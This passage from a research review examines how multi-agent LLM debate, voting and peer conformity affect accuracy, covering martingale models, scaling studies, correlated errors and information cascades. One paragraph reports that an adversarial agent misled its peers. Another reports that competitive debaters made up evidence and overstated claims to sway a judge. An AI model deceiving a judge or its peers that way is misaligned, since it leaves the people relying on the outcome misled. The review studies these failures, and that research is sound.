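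Wynn and colleagues emphasise that debate can do harm even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Their evidence is good for the team of two Llamas and a Mistral, which lost 7 to 8 points on every dataset, but the losses of 0.4 to 2.2 points for two GPTs and a Mistral could be chance. Debate did raise the MMLU score of the team with one of each model by 5.6 points, to 63.4%, still well below the 82.6% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

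During discussion, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones, in both the first and second rounds. Accuracy fell from round to round in many teams, especially on CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Peers may not have caused all these changes, because the study lacked a control like Hao and colleagues', in which agents reconsidered alone.

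*Debate or Vote* covers more ground, with teams of five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Decentralised debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Decentralised debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
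| Centralised debate, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Two rounds of decentralised debate beat the single agent, but the vote did better still with both models. Much of the gap between the vote and debate with Qwen comes from one set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, both scored about 73%. With Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 points without the arithmetic questions. In a smaller test with three copies of GPT-4, debate and voting never differed by more than about 1.5 points.

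### Why discussion may add nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* explains these results with a mathematical model. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and chooses an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, for every answer the agent reads, including its own, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Suppose each of five identical agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, and so has a 60% chance of being right.

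- On average, three of the five answers are right. The weights become 6 and 4, and the chance of being right stays at 60%.
- If all five happen to be right, the weights become 8 and 2, and the chance rises to 80%.
- If only one is right, the weights become 4 and 6, and the chance falls to 40%.

The lucky and unlucky rounds balance out. In general, an agent with total weight S and a probability p of being right reads n answers, of which np are right on average, so

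expected new probability = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that each agent's chance of being right equals the average among the agents whose answers it reads, which is true of identical agents that all read one another. The second is that agents count answers without judging them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, even though debate is supposed to make it more persuasive.

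Discussion slightly lowers the accuracy of the group's vote even when each agent's accuracy is a martingale, meaning that discussion does not change it on average. Voting works because independent errors tend to cancel out, but agents that have read the same answers no longer err independently. In the example, a vote on the opening answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% after one round of discussion and 66.2% after two.

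The measurements fit the model only roughly. The researchers describe the average agent's accuracy as essentially flat across rounds. This is true for most sets, but on formal logic Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. The curves also appear to begin after the first exchange, so they miss its effect. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, while the average debater got 54.0% right in round one. The model doesn't predict the fall in either formal logic or arithmetic. Some of the arithmetic loss may have a mundane cause, such as agents reaching the 512-token limit per answer.

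The first assumption fails when agents hold different evidence. Suppose agent A has read a decisive document and is right 80% of the time, while agent B has not and is right 20% of the time. Each has a total weight of 5. After both agents count both answers, A's expected chance of being right falls to 5/7, or 71%, and B's rises to 2/7, or 29%. Neither agent's chance is a martingale now, but the average of the two is still 50%. *Debate or Vote* proves a similar result for larger teams of agents that differ from one another, provided they all read one another's answers and have equal total weights.

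Different evidence therefore helps the team only if the second assumption fails too. B has to give A's answer more weight because of the document, which is easier if A passes on the relevant passage. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a design that gives agents different evidence so that they have something to learn from one another. However, *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that neither debate nor averaging can yield more information than the agents' combined evidence contains.

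Under other assumptions, debate can beat a vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which shows this under certain conditions for agents that treat their peers' answers as evidence about an underlying concept. The two theorems are compatible because they describe different kinds of agent.

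### Confident peers

Agents could use stated confidence to decide how much weight to give each answer, but this helps only if more confident answers are more likely to be right. Suppose three of the five agents in the earlier example are right. If the right answers count for 1.2 units each and the wrong ones for 0.8, every agent's chance of being right rises from 60% to 65%. If the wrong answers come with more confidence and the weights are reversed, it falls to 55%.

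In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models express high confidence even when they are wrong, and note that a model may also ignore or misread the confidence of others. They therefore trained agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. Before scaling, a wrong answer scores ln(0.1) = −2.3 if stated with 90% confidence and ln(0.4) = −0.9 if stated with 60%. A second reward, for being right after reading peers' answers and confidence, taught the agents to use these signals.

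Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions. Training that rewards right answers may also make the agents better at the task, so a fair test of shared confidence requires that the agents in the majority vote receive the same training.

A debater's confidence does the most damage when the debater is wrong. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) placed one deliberately misleading agent in a debate. The agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, rounds or simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably reduce the harm.

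An agent that is merely misinformed has less power. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three-agent debates with votes in which the same number of agents had received false information. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on an ethics dataset it was 7 to 12 points worse. In a vote, the other two agents could outnumber the misinformed one, but in a debate it could win them over. It did so mainly by disagreeing more often, since its arguments were not unusually persuasive. On another dataset, one correctly informed agent produced 48–81% of the gain from informing all three, whereas one misinformed agent produced only 25–28% of the loss from misinforming all three. Correct information spread more easily than false information there, which is inconsistent with the martingale model.

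### Agreement before criticism

Debate can also fail without a confident peer, if agents agree before anyone examines the answer. Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, coded the exchanges within groups of agents and compared them with those of human groups. When an agent asked its peers for their opinions, they quickly agreed, and the group skipped the critical discussion that people usually have at that point. Knop and colleagues call this an "affirmation-first" dynamic. They compare its effect to the losses that human groups suffer from working together, but attribute it to the pattern of the exchange, not to pressure between individuals.

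The debate instructions may encourage agents to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of different models on finding mistakes in other models' work. In consensus-seeking debates, which follow the 2023 design, agents tended to repeat each other's arguments almost word for word and settled disagreements largely without regard to who was right. A strong agent paired with a weaker one often gave up its correct judgment, so the pair scored close to the average of its members.

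Telling agents to compete does not solve the problem. In the competitive version, each debater defended an assigned verdict before a judge, and the debaters made up evidence and overstated their claims. Chen and colleagues explain this with game theory. A debater that gains only from winning has no incentive to be informative, so there is an equilibrium in which the messages reveal nothing about the truth and neither side gains by changing its strategy. An ideal judge would ignore the messages and be no worse off, but a real judge can be misled. When GPT-4o-mini debated the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the judge scored 24.9 out of 100, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found competitive debates that do inform the judge, so competition can produce informative debates but does not guarantee them.

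### When debate beats a vote

Debate can help most when the majority is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports a lasting gain over voting for Qwen3-4B, a small model. It also tested teams whose members had slightly different weights, and debate gained more when the vote more often missed a right answer that was available at the start. Similarly, in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, debate beat the matched votes by up to 24 points for two of the three models once at least two of the three agents were misinformed.

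Zhu and colleagues sample extra answers and start the debate with as many different ones as possible, to make it more likely that at least one is right. But this can remove a correct majority. Suppose that six of ten sampled answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways. A vote among the ten would easily choose the right answer, but the most varied set of five contains one right answer and four wrong ones. The debaters would have to recognise the right answer on its merits, because they could no longer see that it was the most common. Zhu and colleagues prove that variety helps if the chance of success does not fall as the number of distinct answers grows, but that condition may not hold in this example.

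### Protecting right answers

Asking agents to value accuracy did not stop them from giving up right answers. When Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff for each right answer and should maximise it, the agents gave up right answers no less often, and in many cases more often.

*Debate or Vote* instead tests two changes to the debate procedure. In the first, an agent whose answer matched the majority kept it for the next round. In the second, each agent adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise answered afresh. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds of decentralised debate to about 76.3%. That is two to three points better than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% from a vote without discussion, so the changes mostly reversed the loss caused by debate.

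A third version used the answer key to lock in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, and reached 82.9% after five rounds. This is not a realistic target for discussion, because even agents that changed their answers at random would improve if every right answer were locked in.

Chen and colleagues had more success by requiring evidence. In their collaborative debates, agents must support claims with quotations, which a program checks word for word against the source. They also look for flaws in their own case, concede the other side's correct points and state their confidence. Agents debate only if their opening answers differ. The judge then reads the whole exchange, including any remaining disagreement.

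Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, this design beat the stronger agent by 2.1 or 2.6 points, depending on which of the two was the judge. It also beat votes that used more model calls. The measure, F2, gives more weight to finding mistakes than to avoiding false alarms, so an agent that raises many false alarms can still score well. But in the main test, on judging whether questions are answerable, the scores imply that the pair found about 90% of the mistakes, compared with 78% for GPT-4o-mini alone, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 65%.

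The benefit depended on the partner model. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the much weaker Mistral-Small, the pair scored 1.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. On GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B already scored about 91%, collaborative debate with Llama-3.1-8B did not improve on that.

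## Whether more capable models conform less

Many of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024, and companies now build teams from much stronger ones. If stronger models keep their correct answers more often when others disagree, the conformity problem may already be fading. A "stronger" model may be larger, be more likely to get a given question right, reason before it answers, or have newer training. These advantages often go together, but they don't all affect conformity in the same way.

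### Larger and smaller models

The best evidence that size helps comes from Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, who built a test called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which require reasoning. Each model answered alone and then with six scripted peers, under four protocols:

- **Wrong guidance:** the peers all give the same wrong answer.
- **Correct guidance:** the peers all give the right answer.
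- **Trust:** the peers give right answers in earlier rounds, then a wrong one.
- **Doubt:** the peers give wrong answers in earlier rounds, then the right one.

The model was never told which of the earlier answers were right. The table shows how often it got a question wrong that it had answered correctly alone, and how often, when given correct guidance, it corrected an answer that it had got wrong alone.

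| Model (billions of parameters) | Wrong guidance: right answers lost | Correct guidance: wrong answers corrected | Trust: right answers lost | Doubt: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (7) | 95.3% | 98.7% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 (72) | 28.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 61.1% | 70.9% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 (70) | 14.7% | 35.9% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 35.3% | 32.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
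| Llama 3.1 (70) | 9.2% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (405) | 10.0% | 29.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

In all three families, the model with about 70 billion parameters gave up far fewer right answers when its peers were wrong than the smallest model did. It also accepted fewer corrections, though this may be partly because the questions that a larger model gets wrong tend to be harder. The largest Llama 3.1 model gave up about as many right answers as the 70-billion-parameter one, but accepted more than twice as many corrections.

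Weng and colleagues conclude that larger models are more independent. They measure independence as the share of originally right answers that a model keeps under both the trust and the doubt protocols, and for Qwen2 this share rose with size from 19.6% to 57.6%. But the doubt protocol doesn't test conformity, because the peers end up giving the same right answer that the model gave alone, and a model that drops this answer is moving away from them. Qwen2's losses under doubt barely changed with size, so its gain in independence came from resisting wrong peers.

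*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared a broader set of 23 open-weight models from 19 families and found almost no correlation between size and conformity. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it on 22.8% of the MMLU exam questions that they had got right alone. The correlation between this rate and the number of parameters a model uses at a time was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. The correlation with MMLU accuracy was −0.64, so models that scored higher on MMLU tended to conform less.

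These results are compatible. Weng and colleagues compared models within a family, which share much of their training. Hussain and Nielbo compared models from 19 families, and differences in training between those families could hide an effect of size. They also included no model with fewer than 14 billion total parameters, while the highest conformity rates under wrong guidance in BenchForm came from models with 7 or 8 billion.

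Soffer and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The six that could solve at least 70% of the tasks alone conformed in 10.4% of trials, compared with 13.3% for all 12. These averages imply a rate of about 16% for the other six, but one of those, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed in 40.8% of trials. The remaining five average about 11%, so one small model accounts for most of the difference between the two groups.

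Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.448 (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.81 to +0.17, so the data are consistent with either a strong negative correlation or none. The correlation between size and conformity was similar. Soffer and colleagues conclude that larger models conform less because they solve more tasks, but size and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.95, so their effects are hard to separate in a sample of twelve models.

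### Easy and hard questions

The link with difficulty is clearer. According to Soffer and colleagues, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that conformity rose as accuracy fell across MMLU's 57 subjects, with a correlation of −0.78. Hussain and Nielbo found a correlation of −0.92 when they averaged each subject over their 23 models. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Llama-3-8B did significantly worse when its peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but adding more peers made little difference when they gave different answers, so the format of the conversation did not cause the drop.

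Individual models show the same pattern. For each of the twelve models, Soffer and colleagues ranked nine tasks by how difficult the other eleven found them, then compared this ranking with how often the model conformed on each task. The rank correlation averaged +0.48 (p = 0.002), so models tended to conform more on harder tasks.

Lucky guesses explain some of this. Suppose a model knows the answers to some four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. If its accuracy is a, then 1 − a of its answers are wrong guesses. Since a guess is wrong three times as often as it is right, (1 − a)/3 are lucky ones, and

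share of right answers that are lucky guesses = (1 − a) / (3a).

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, lucky guesses make up 2% of its right answers on an easy test where it scores 95%, and 33% on a hard test where it scores 50%. If wrong peers can get it to change 10% of the answers it knows and 80% of its lucky guesses, it changes 11% of its right answers on the easy test and 33% on the hard one. Its measured conformity triples, although it is equally likely to change an answer it knows on either test.

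On the science questions in GPQA, the models tested by Hussain and Nielbo averaged 36.9%, so up to 57% of their right answers could have been guesses. The models adopted the peers' wrong answer on 54.8% of the questions they had got right. To reduce the effect of luck, Hussain and Nielbo also did an analysis limited to right answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. When four peers contradicted these answers, the models gave up 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. The filter is imperfect because it also removes answers that a model knew but defended weakly. Even with this filter, the models conformed more than twice as often on GPQA, the harder test, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

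### Answering with and without reasoning

Asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering is one of the simplest ways to make it more capable. When Soffer and colleagues did this, average conformity fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. It fell from 27.8% to 14.3% for models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and from 7.1% to 2.6% for those with at least 27 billion.

Reasoning also strengthened the link between capability and lower conformity. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between conformity and accuracy went from −0.45 to −0.66, and the correlation between conformity and size went from −0.47 to −0.78. Within a single task, the models that were better at it conformed less when they reasoned (an average correlation of −0.42) but not when they answered immediately (+0.15, which could easily be chance). This is probably because reasoning protects a model only if it leads to the right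 answer, and stronger models reach the right answer more often.

The majorities in that experiment were always wrong, whereas Qu and colleagues also tested peers who were right. In their four small models, reasoning cut the rate of harmful revision under unanimously wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also reduced beneficial revision. They suggest this is because the model's first chain of reasoning stays in the conversation. If that reasoning supports a wrong answer, the model may keep following it even when every peer disagrees.

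Hussain and Nielbo instead asked their models to reason from scratch with the peers' answers visible. They also divided the MMLU subjects into those where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and those that depend mainly on memory. The table shows the effect of reasoning in percentage points. SimpleQA consists of factual questions with free-text answers.

| Questions | Right answers kept when peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right |
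|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answer can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, answer has to be remembered | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Reasoning improved both resistance to wrong peers and acceptance of right ones only where the models could usually work out the answer. They rarely managed this on GPQA, although its questions can often be worked out. Hussain and Nielbo argue that a successful derivation gives a model new evidence about who is right, whereas an instruction to be careful only changes how much weight the model gives to its peers. They tested five prompts with instructions to answer immediately, and every one that significantly increased resistance to wrong peers also reduced acceptance of right ones. With the strongest prompt from earlier research, an instruction to reflect, models kept 7.9 points more of their right answers on MMLU but accepted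 15.3 points fewer corrections.

Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects after seeing differences between the three datasets, so the result needs confirming on new questions. However, their division follows a written criterion, and a person who knew only that criterion assigned 56 of the 57 subjects to the same groups.

### Older and newer models

In BenchForm, the newer Llama 3.1 models were harder to influence in either direction than Llama 3 models of the same size. The share of right answers lost under wrong guidance fell from 61.1% to 35.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 14.7% to 9.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The share of wrong answers corrected fell even more sharply, from 70.9% to 32.3% for the smaller model and from 35.9% to 12.0% for the larger one.

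They also did worse under the doubt protocol. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost 91.2% of its right answers when peers who had previously been wrong gave the same answer, compared with 70.7% for its predecessor. Weng and colleagues suggest that larger, better training data and training on longer texts made the newer models more resistant, but note that too few details have been published to establish the cause. Newer models are not always steadier, however. The steadiest of Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models on MMLU and GPQA was Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, released in 2024, although the set included models from 2026.

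Few of these experiments include the strongest models of 2026. One exception is *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), which tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the gap in ten English sentences 100 times. It then chose between the word it had picked most often and one it had picked less often, first alone and then after seeing up to ten invented participants choose the less common word. The options also included two filler words, which the models hardly ever chose.

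| Alternative to the favourite word | Average rise in choosing the participants' word, with ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often gave by itself | 49 points |
| A word it never gave, with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never gave, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never gave, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

For example, one sentence described how a student felt when she saw trigonometry problems in an exam. When choosing alone, GPT-6 Sol always preferred "dread" to "anxiety". After five participants had chosen "anxiety", it chose "anxiety" 96% of the time. It never chose "excitement", however many participants did.

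All six models therefore conformed, but hardly ever to a word that clearly changed the meaning. Among words that a model often gave when answering alone, the average rise with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures don't show which model is more independent, because each model's questions depended on its favourite words. The sentences also have no single right answer, so switching from "dread" to "anxiety" is not a mistake. The experiment included no older models, so it can't show whether conformity has declined.

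### Harder work for stronger models

The results on difficulty suggest that lower conformity on old tests may be weak evidence of how a stronger model will behave in use. Suppose conformity depends only on a model's accuracy on a type of question, so that a model with 70% accuracy abandons 30% of its right answers when its peers are wrong, and a model with 95% accuracy abandons 10%. A new model that raises accuracy on an old test from 70% to 95% will then conform a third as often on that test. But people give stronger models harder work, and on tasks that the new model gets right only 70% of the time, it will again abandon 30% of its right answers.

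Some evidence supports this argument. The same 23 models conformed more than twice as often on GPQA as on MMLU. Soffer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bellina and colleagues on models that interpret images, in which the larger models conformed less on simple tasks but were as vulnerable as small ones at the limit of their ability.

The argument assumes that two models with the same success rate conform equally, which is doubtful. Conformity on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% among Hussain and Nielbo's models, and the models ranked in almost the same order on GPQA, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Accuracy accounts for only about 41% of the variation between models on MMLU (the square of the −0.64 correlation) and 24% on GPQA, too little to explain such a stable order. Some models are evidently easier to sway than others for reasons that have little to do with how much they know.

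Whether a model can check its answer may also matter more than difficulty. The models gave up 71.0% of their right answers on SimpleQA, even though a right answer there is rarely a lucky guess, because there are no options to choose from. A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but it has no way to confirm a date it remembers. Accuracy was also only weakly correlated with conformity on SimpleQA (−0.17 across models).

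The fall in conformity on old tests therefore probably overstates how much stronger models will improve in use, though some improvement is likely. A stronger model given harder mathematics or programming may well resist its peers' wrong answers better than its predecessor, because it can work out the answer or run the code. This is less likely for work that depends on memory or judgment. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a fact or using another tool would protect a model even where reasoning fails, but did not test this.

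Several features of the experiments make the trend hard to measure. A model that already gets nearly every question right and almost never conforms has little room to improve, and gives few wrong answers on which to test corrections. The scripted peers' wrong answers may also be too easy to reject. Hussain and Nielbo used a formula to pick the wrong option on multiple-choice questions, regardless of how plausible it was. The strongest models rejected implausible words but often accepted plausible ones, so arbitrary wrong answers may make them look more independent than they would be among live peers, whose mistakes are likely to be more convincing.

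### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether capability itself protects a model, researchers would have to give each model questions that are equally hard for it. Hussain and Nielbo tested right and wrong peers, but gave all models the same questions. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou built questions around each model's own answers, but there was no right answer to defend. An experiment could combine the two approaches:

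1. Each model answers a large pool of questions 20 times alone. The researchers select questions that it gets right about 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, so a stronger model receives harder questions.
2. The model answers the selected questions again in new runs, to provide a fresh baseline. Some questions will have landed in the 90% group by luck, and reusing the old answers would make peers appear to do more harm than they did.
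3. It then answers after its peers unanimously give the right answer, after they unanimously give a wrong one, and after it reads irrelevant text of the same length. The wrong answer is the model's own most common mistake, which makes it about equally tempting for every model.
4. The researchers repeat the experiment with and without reasoning, and separate questions whose answers a model can work out from those it has to remember.

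The researchers would measure how much peers change the model's accuracy. For example, wrong peers might reduce it from 70% to 50%, and right peers might raise it to 85%. Because the researchers would compare accuracy over many runs, they would not have to decide whether any single right answer was a guess.

If difficulty alone determines conformity, weak and strong models that start with the same accuracy will change by the same amount. If capability protects models from being misled, stronger models will lose less accuracy when their peers are wrong and gain at least as much when their peers are right. If stronger models lose less but also gain less, they are only less likely to change their answers, whether their peers are right or wrong.

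The experiment would need about 290 right answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, between a model that gives up 30% of its right answers and one that gives up 20%. The hardest part may be finding enough questions that the strongest models get right only half the time, because the researchers must also be sure of the right answers.

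## Herding and shared errors in groups of copies

A group can agree on a wrong answer because its members share an error or because they herd. Agents can share an error without exchanging messages, as with the five fraud-detection agents that Reid and colleagues imagine. In herding, agents follow the group's visible choice and stop adding their own evidence, so the group settles early. The final answers can be the same in both cases, but stopping communication between agents removes only the harm from herding.

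### Why a vote needs independent mistakes

The more the voters' errors overlap, the less a majority vote helps. If 15 agents each answer two-choice questions correctly 70% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 5% of the time when they err independently and 30% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

Real groups fall in between. Let r be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always wrong together. Correlation makes the share of wrong agents vary more from question to question. If each of n agents is wrong with probability q, the variance of that share is

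- q(1 − q) / n, if the errors are independent;
- q(1 − q) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n, if they are correlated.

A smaller group of independent agents would have the same variance if its size were

effective number of voters = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Ten agents whose errors have a correlation r of 0.5 therefore count as 10 / 5.5 = 1.8 independent voters, and a hundred count as 1.98. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number stays below 1/r, which is 2 in this case, however many agents a developer adds.

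The effective number is only a rough guide to how often the vote is wrong. Suppose that the 15 agents share one answer on half of all questions and err independently on the other half. Then r is 0.5, the effective number is 1.9, and the vote is wrong 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% of the time. An approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which uses only each agent's accuracy and the effective number, gives 27.5%. A low effective number is still a good reason to distrust a unanimous vote.

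### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and one from 349, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% in the smaller collection and 42% in the larger one. If the models had chosen wrong options at random, the averages would have been 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

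Random choice is a weak baseline, because most questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share errors, since they would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. The agreement rate cannot be used as r in the formula above, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions.

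*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) connects shared errors to voting. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The 98.4% figure overstates the models' combined knowledge, because if every question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

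Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Kohli then simulated how well a vote would do if the models kept their individual error patterns but erred independently.

| Task | r | Effective voters | Vote of nine | Best single model | Simulated independent vote |
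|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation fits better?) | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (which reply is better?) | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason before answering raised r to 0.46, so their reasoning tended to lead them to the same mistakes. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy recovered very little of the gap.

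For the first three tasks, the right answer is the label that most of 100 people chose. Some items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with a narrow majority has not clearly made an error. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 voters.

Kohli calls this pattern herding. The models never saw one another's verdicts, so in the terms used here it is shared error.

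### How a cascade loses evidence

Herding can produce a wrong consensus even when every agent has independent evidence and uses it sensibly. Two papers separately described how this happens in 1992, one by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the other, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. An information cascade begins when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own evidence.

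Suppose agents take turns choosing between two answers. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier agents' choices but not their signals. When the evidence is tied, an agent follows its own signal.

1. The first agent follows its signal, because it has nothing else.
2. The second agent also follows its signal. Either the signal agrees with the first choice, or the evidence is tied.
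3. If the first two choices agree, the third agent copies them whatever its own signal is, because two signals outweigh one. Its choice reveals nothing new, so the fourth agent is in the same position, and everyone afterwards copies too.
4. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the position of the first.

Each pair of agents is right together 49% of the time (0.7²), wrong together 9% of the time (0.3²), and split the remaining 42%, in which case the process starts again. The sequence therefore locks onto the wrong answer with probability

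0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%.

A vote on 15 such signals would be wrong only 5% of the time. The sequence does worse because its answer is usually fixed after two or four agents, and the later agents' signals never reach the group. Even a very long sequence is only about as reliable as a vote of five independent agents, which is wrong 16.3% of the time. Yet no agent has a reason to behave differently, since following its own signal would make it wrong 30% of the time.

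The chance of a wrong cascade depends on how agents break ties. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) assumes they toss a coin, which makes the second agent's choice less informative and lets cascades start sooner. With 70% signals, this raises that chance to 24.7%.

Cascades are also easy to break, because the evidence behind them never amounts to more than two signals. If somebody publishes one piece of contrary evidence of the same quality, the next agent has a reason to use its own signal again. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this weakness to explain why the behaviour of large groups can be fragile.

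In a team of language models, a private signal might be a document that only one agent has read, or the agent's own attempt at the problem. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that idealised versions of these agents herd in finite time and discard their private observations. The proof doesn't establish how often real models do so. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that social influence need not cause a cascade unless agents' choices affect what later agents see. Conformity tests with scripted peers lack this feedback.

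The order in which agents answer also matters. A debate preserves every agent's signal because the agents write their opening answers separately, but a team whose members speak in turn can lose most of these signals.

Herding loses less evidence when agents share errors. In the earlier example, 15 agents share one answer on half of all questions. If they answer in turn, the group is wrong 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 15.5% = 22.8% of the time, compared with 17.5% if they vote without seeing each other's answers. Herding adds 5.3 points to the error rate, half of the 10.5 points it adds when all errors are independent. For copies of one model that read the same documents, herding may therefore add fewer errors than cascade theory suggests, because a vote among isolated copies is already less accurate.

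### How group size changes a bias

Experiments on larger groups often use questions without a right answer, so the group's choice depends only on the agents' preferences and their influence on one another.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents pick one of two words at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game ends when the words have matched in nearly all recent encounters.

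Flint and colleagues represented the update rule as a table. With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, and for each one they recorded the probability that the model would choose either word. A simulation then draws choices from the table without calling the model, which makes groups of thousands of agents practical. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model), using eleven pairs of words. All the agents in a group were copies of one model.

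Interaction changed the models' preferences in three ways:

- It magnified a preference. Agents that leaned slightly towards a word agreed on it much more often than they chose it alone.
- It created one. GPT-4o was neutral between "White" and "African" at the start, but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 always.
- It reversed one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

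Neutral agents produced a biased group here because GPT-4o was neutral only when its memory was empty. If it had treated the two words alike whatever its memory contained, neither could have won more often than the other, so its response to past encounters must have favoured "African".

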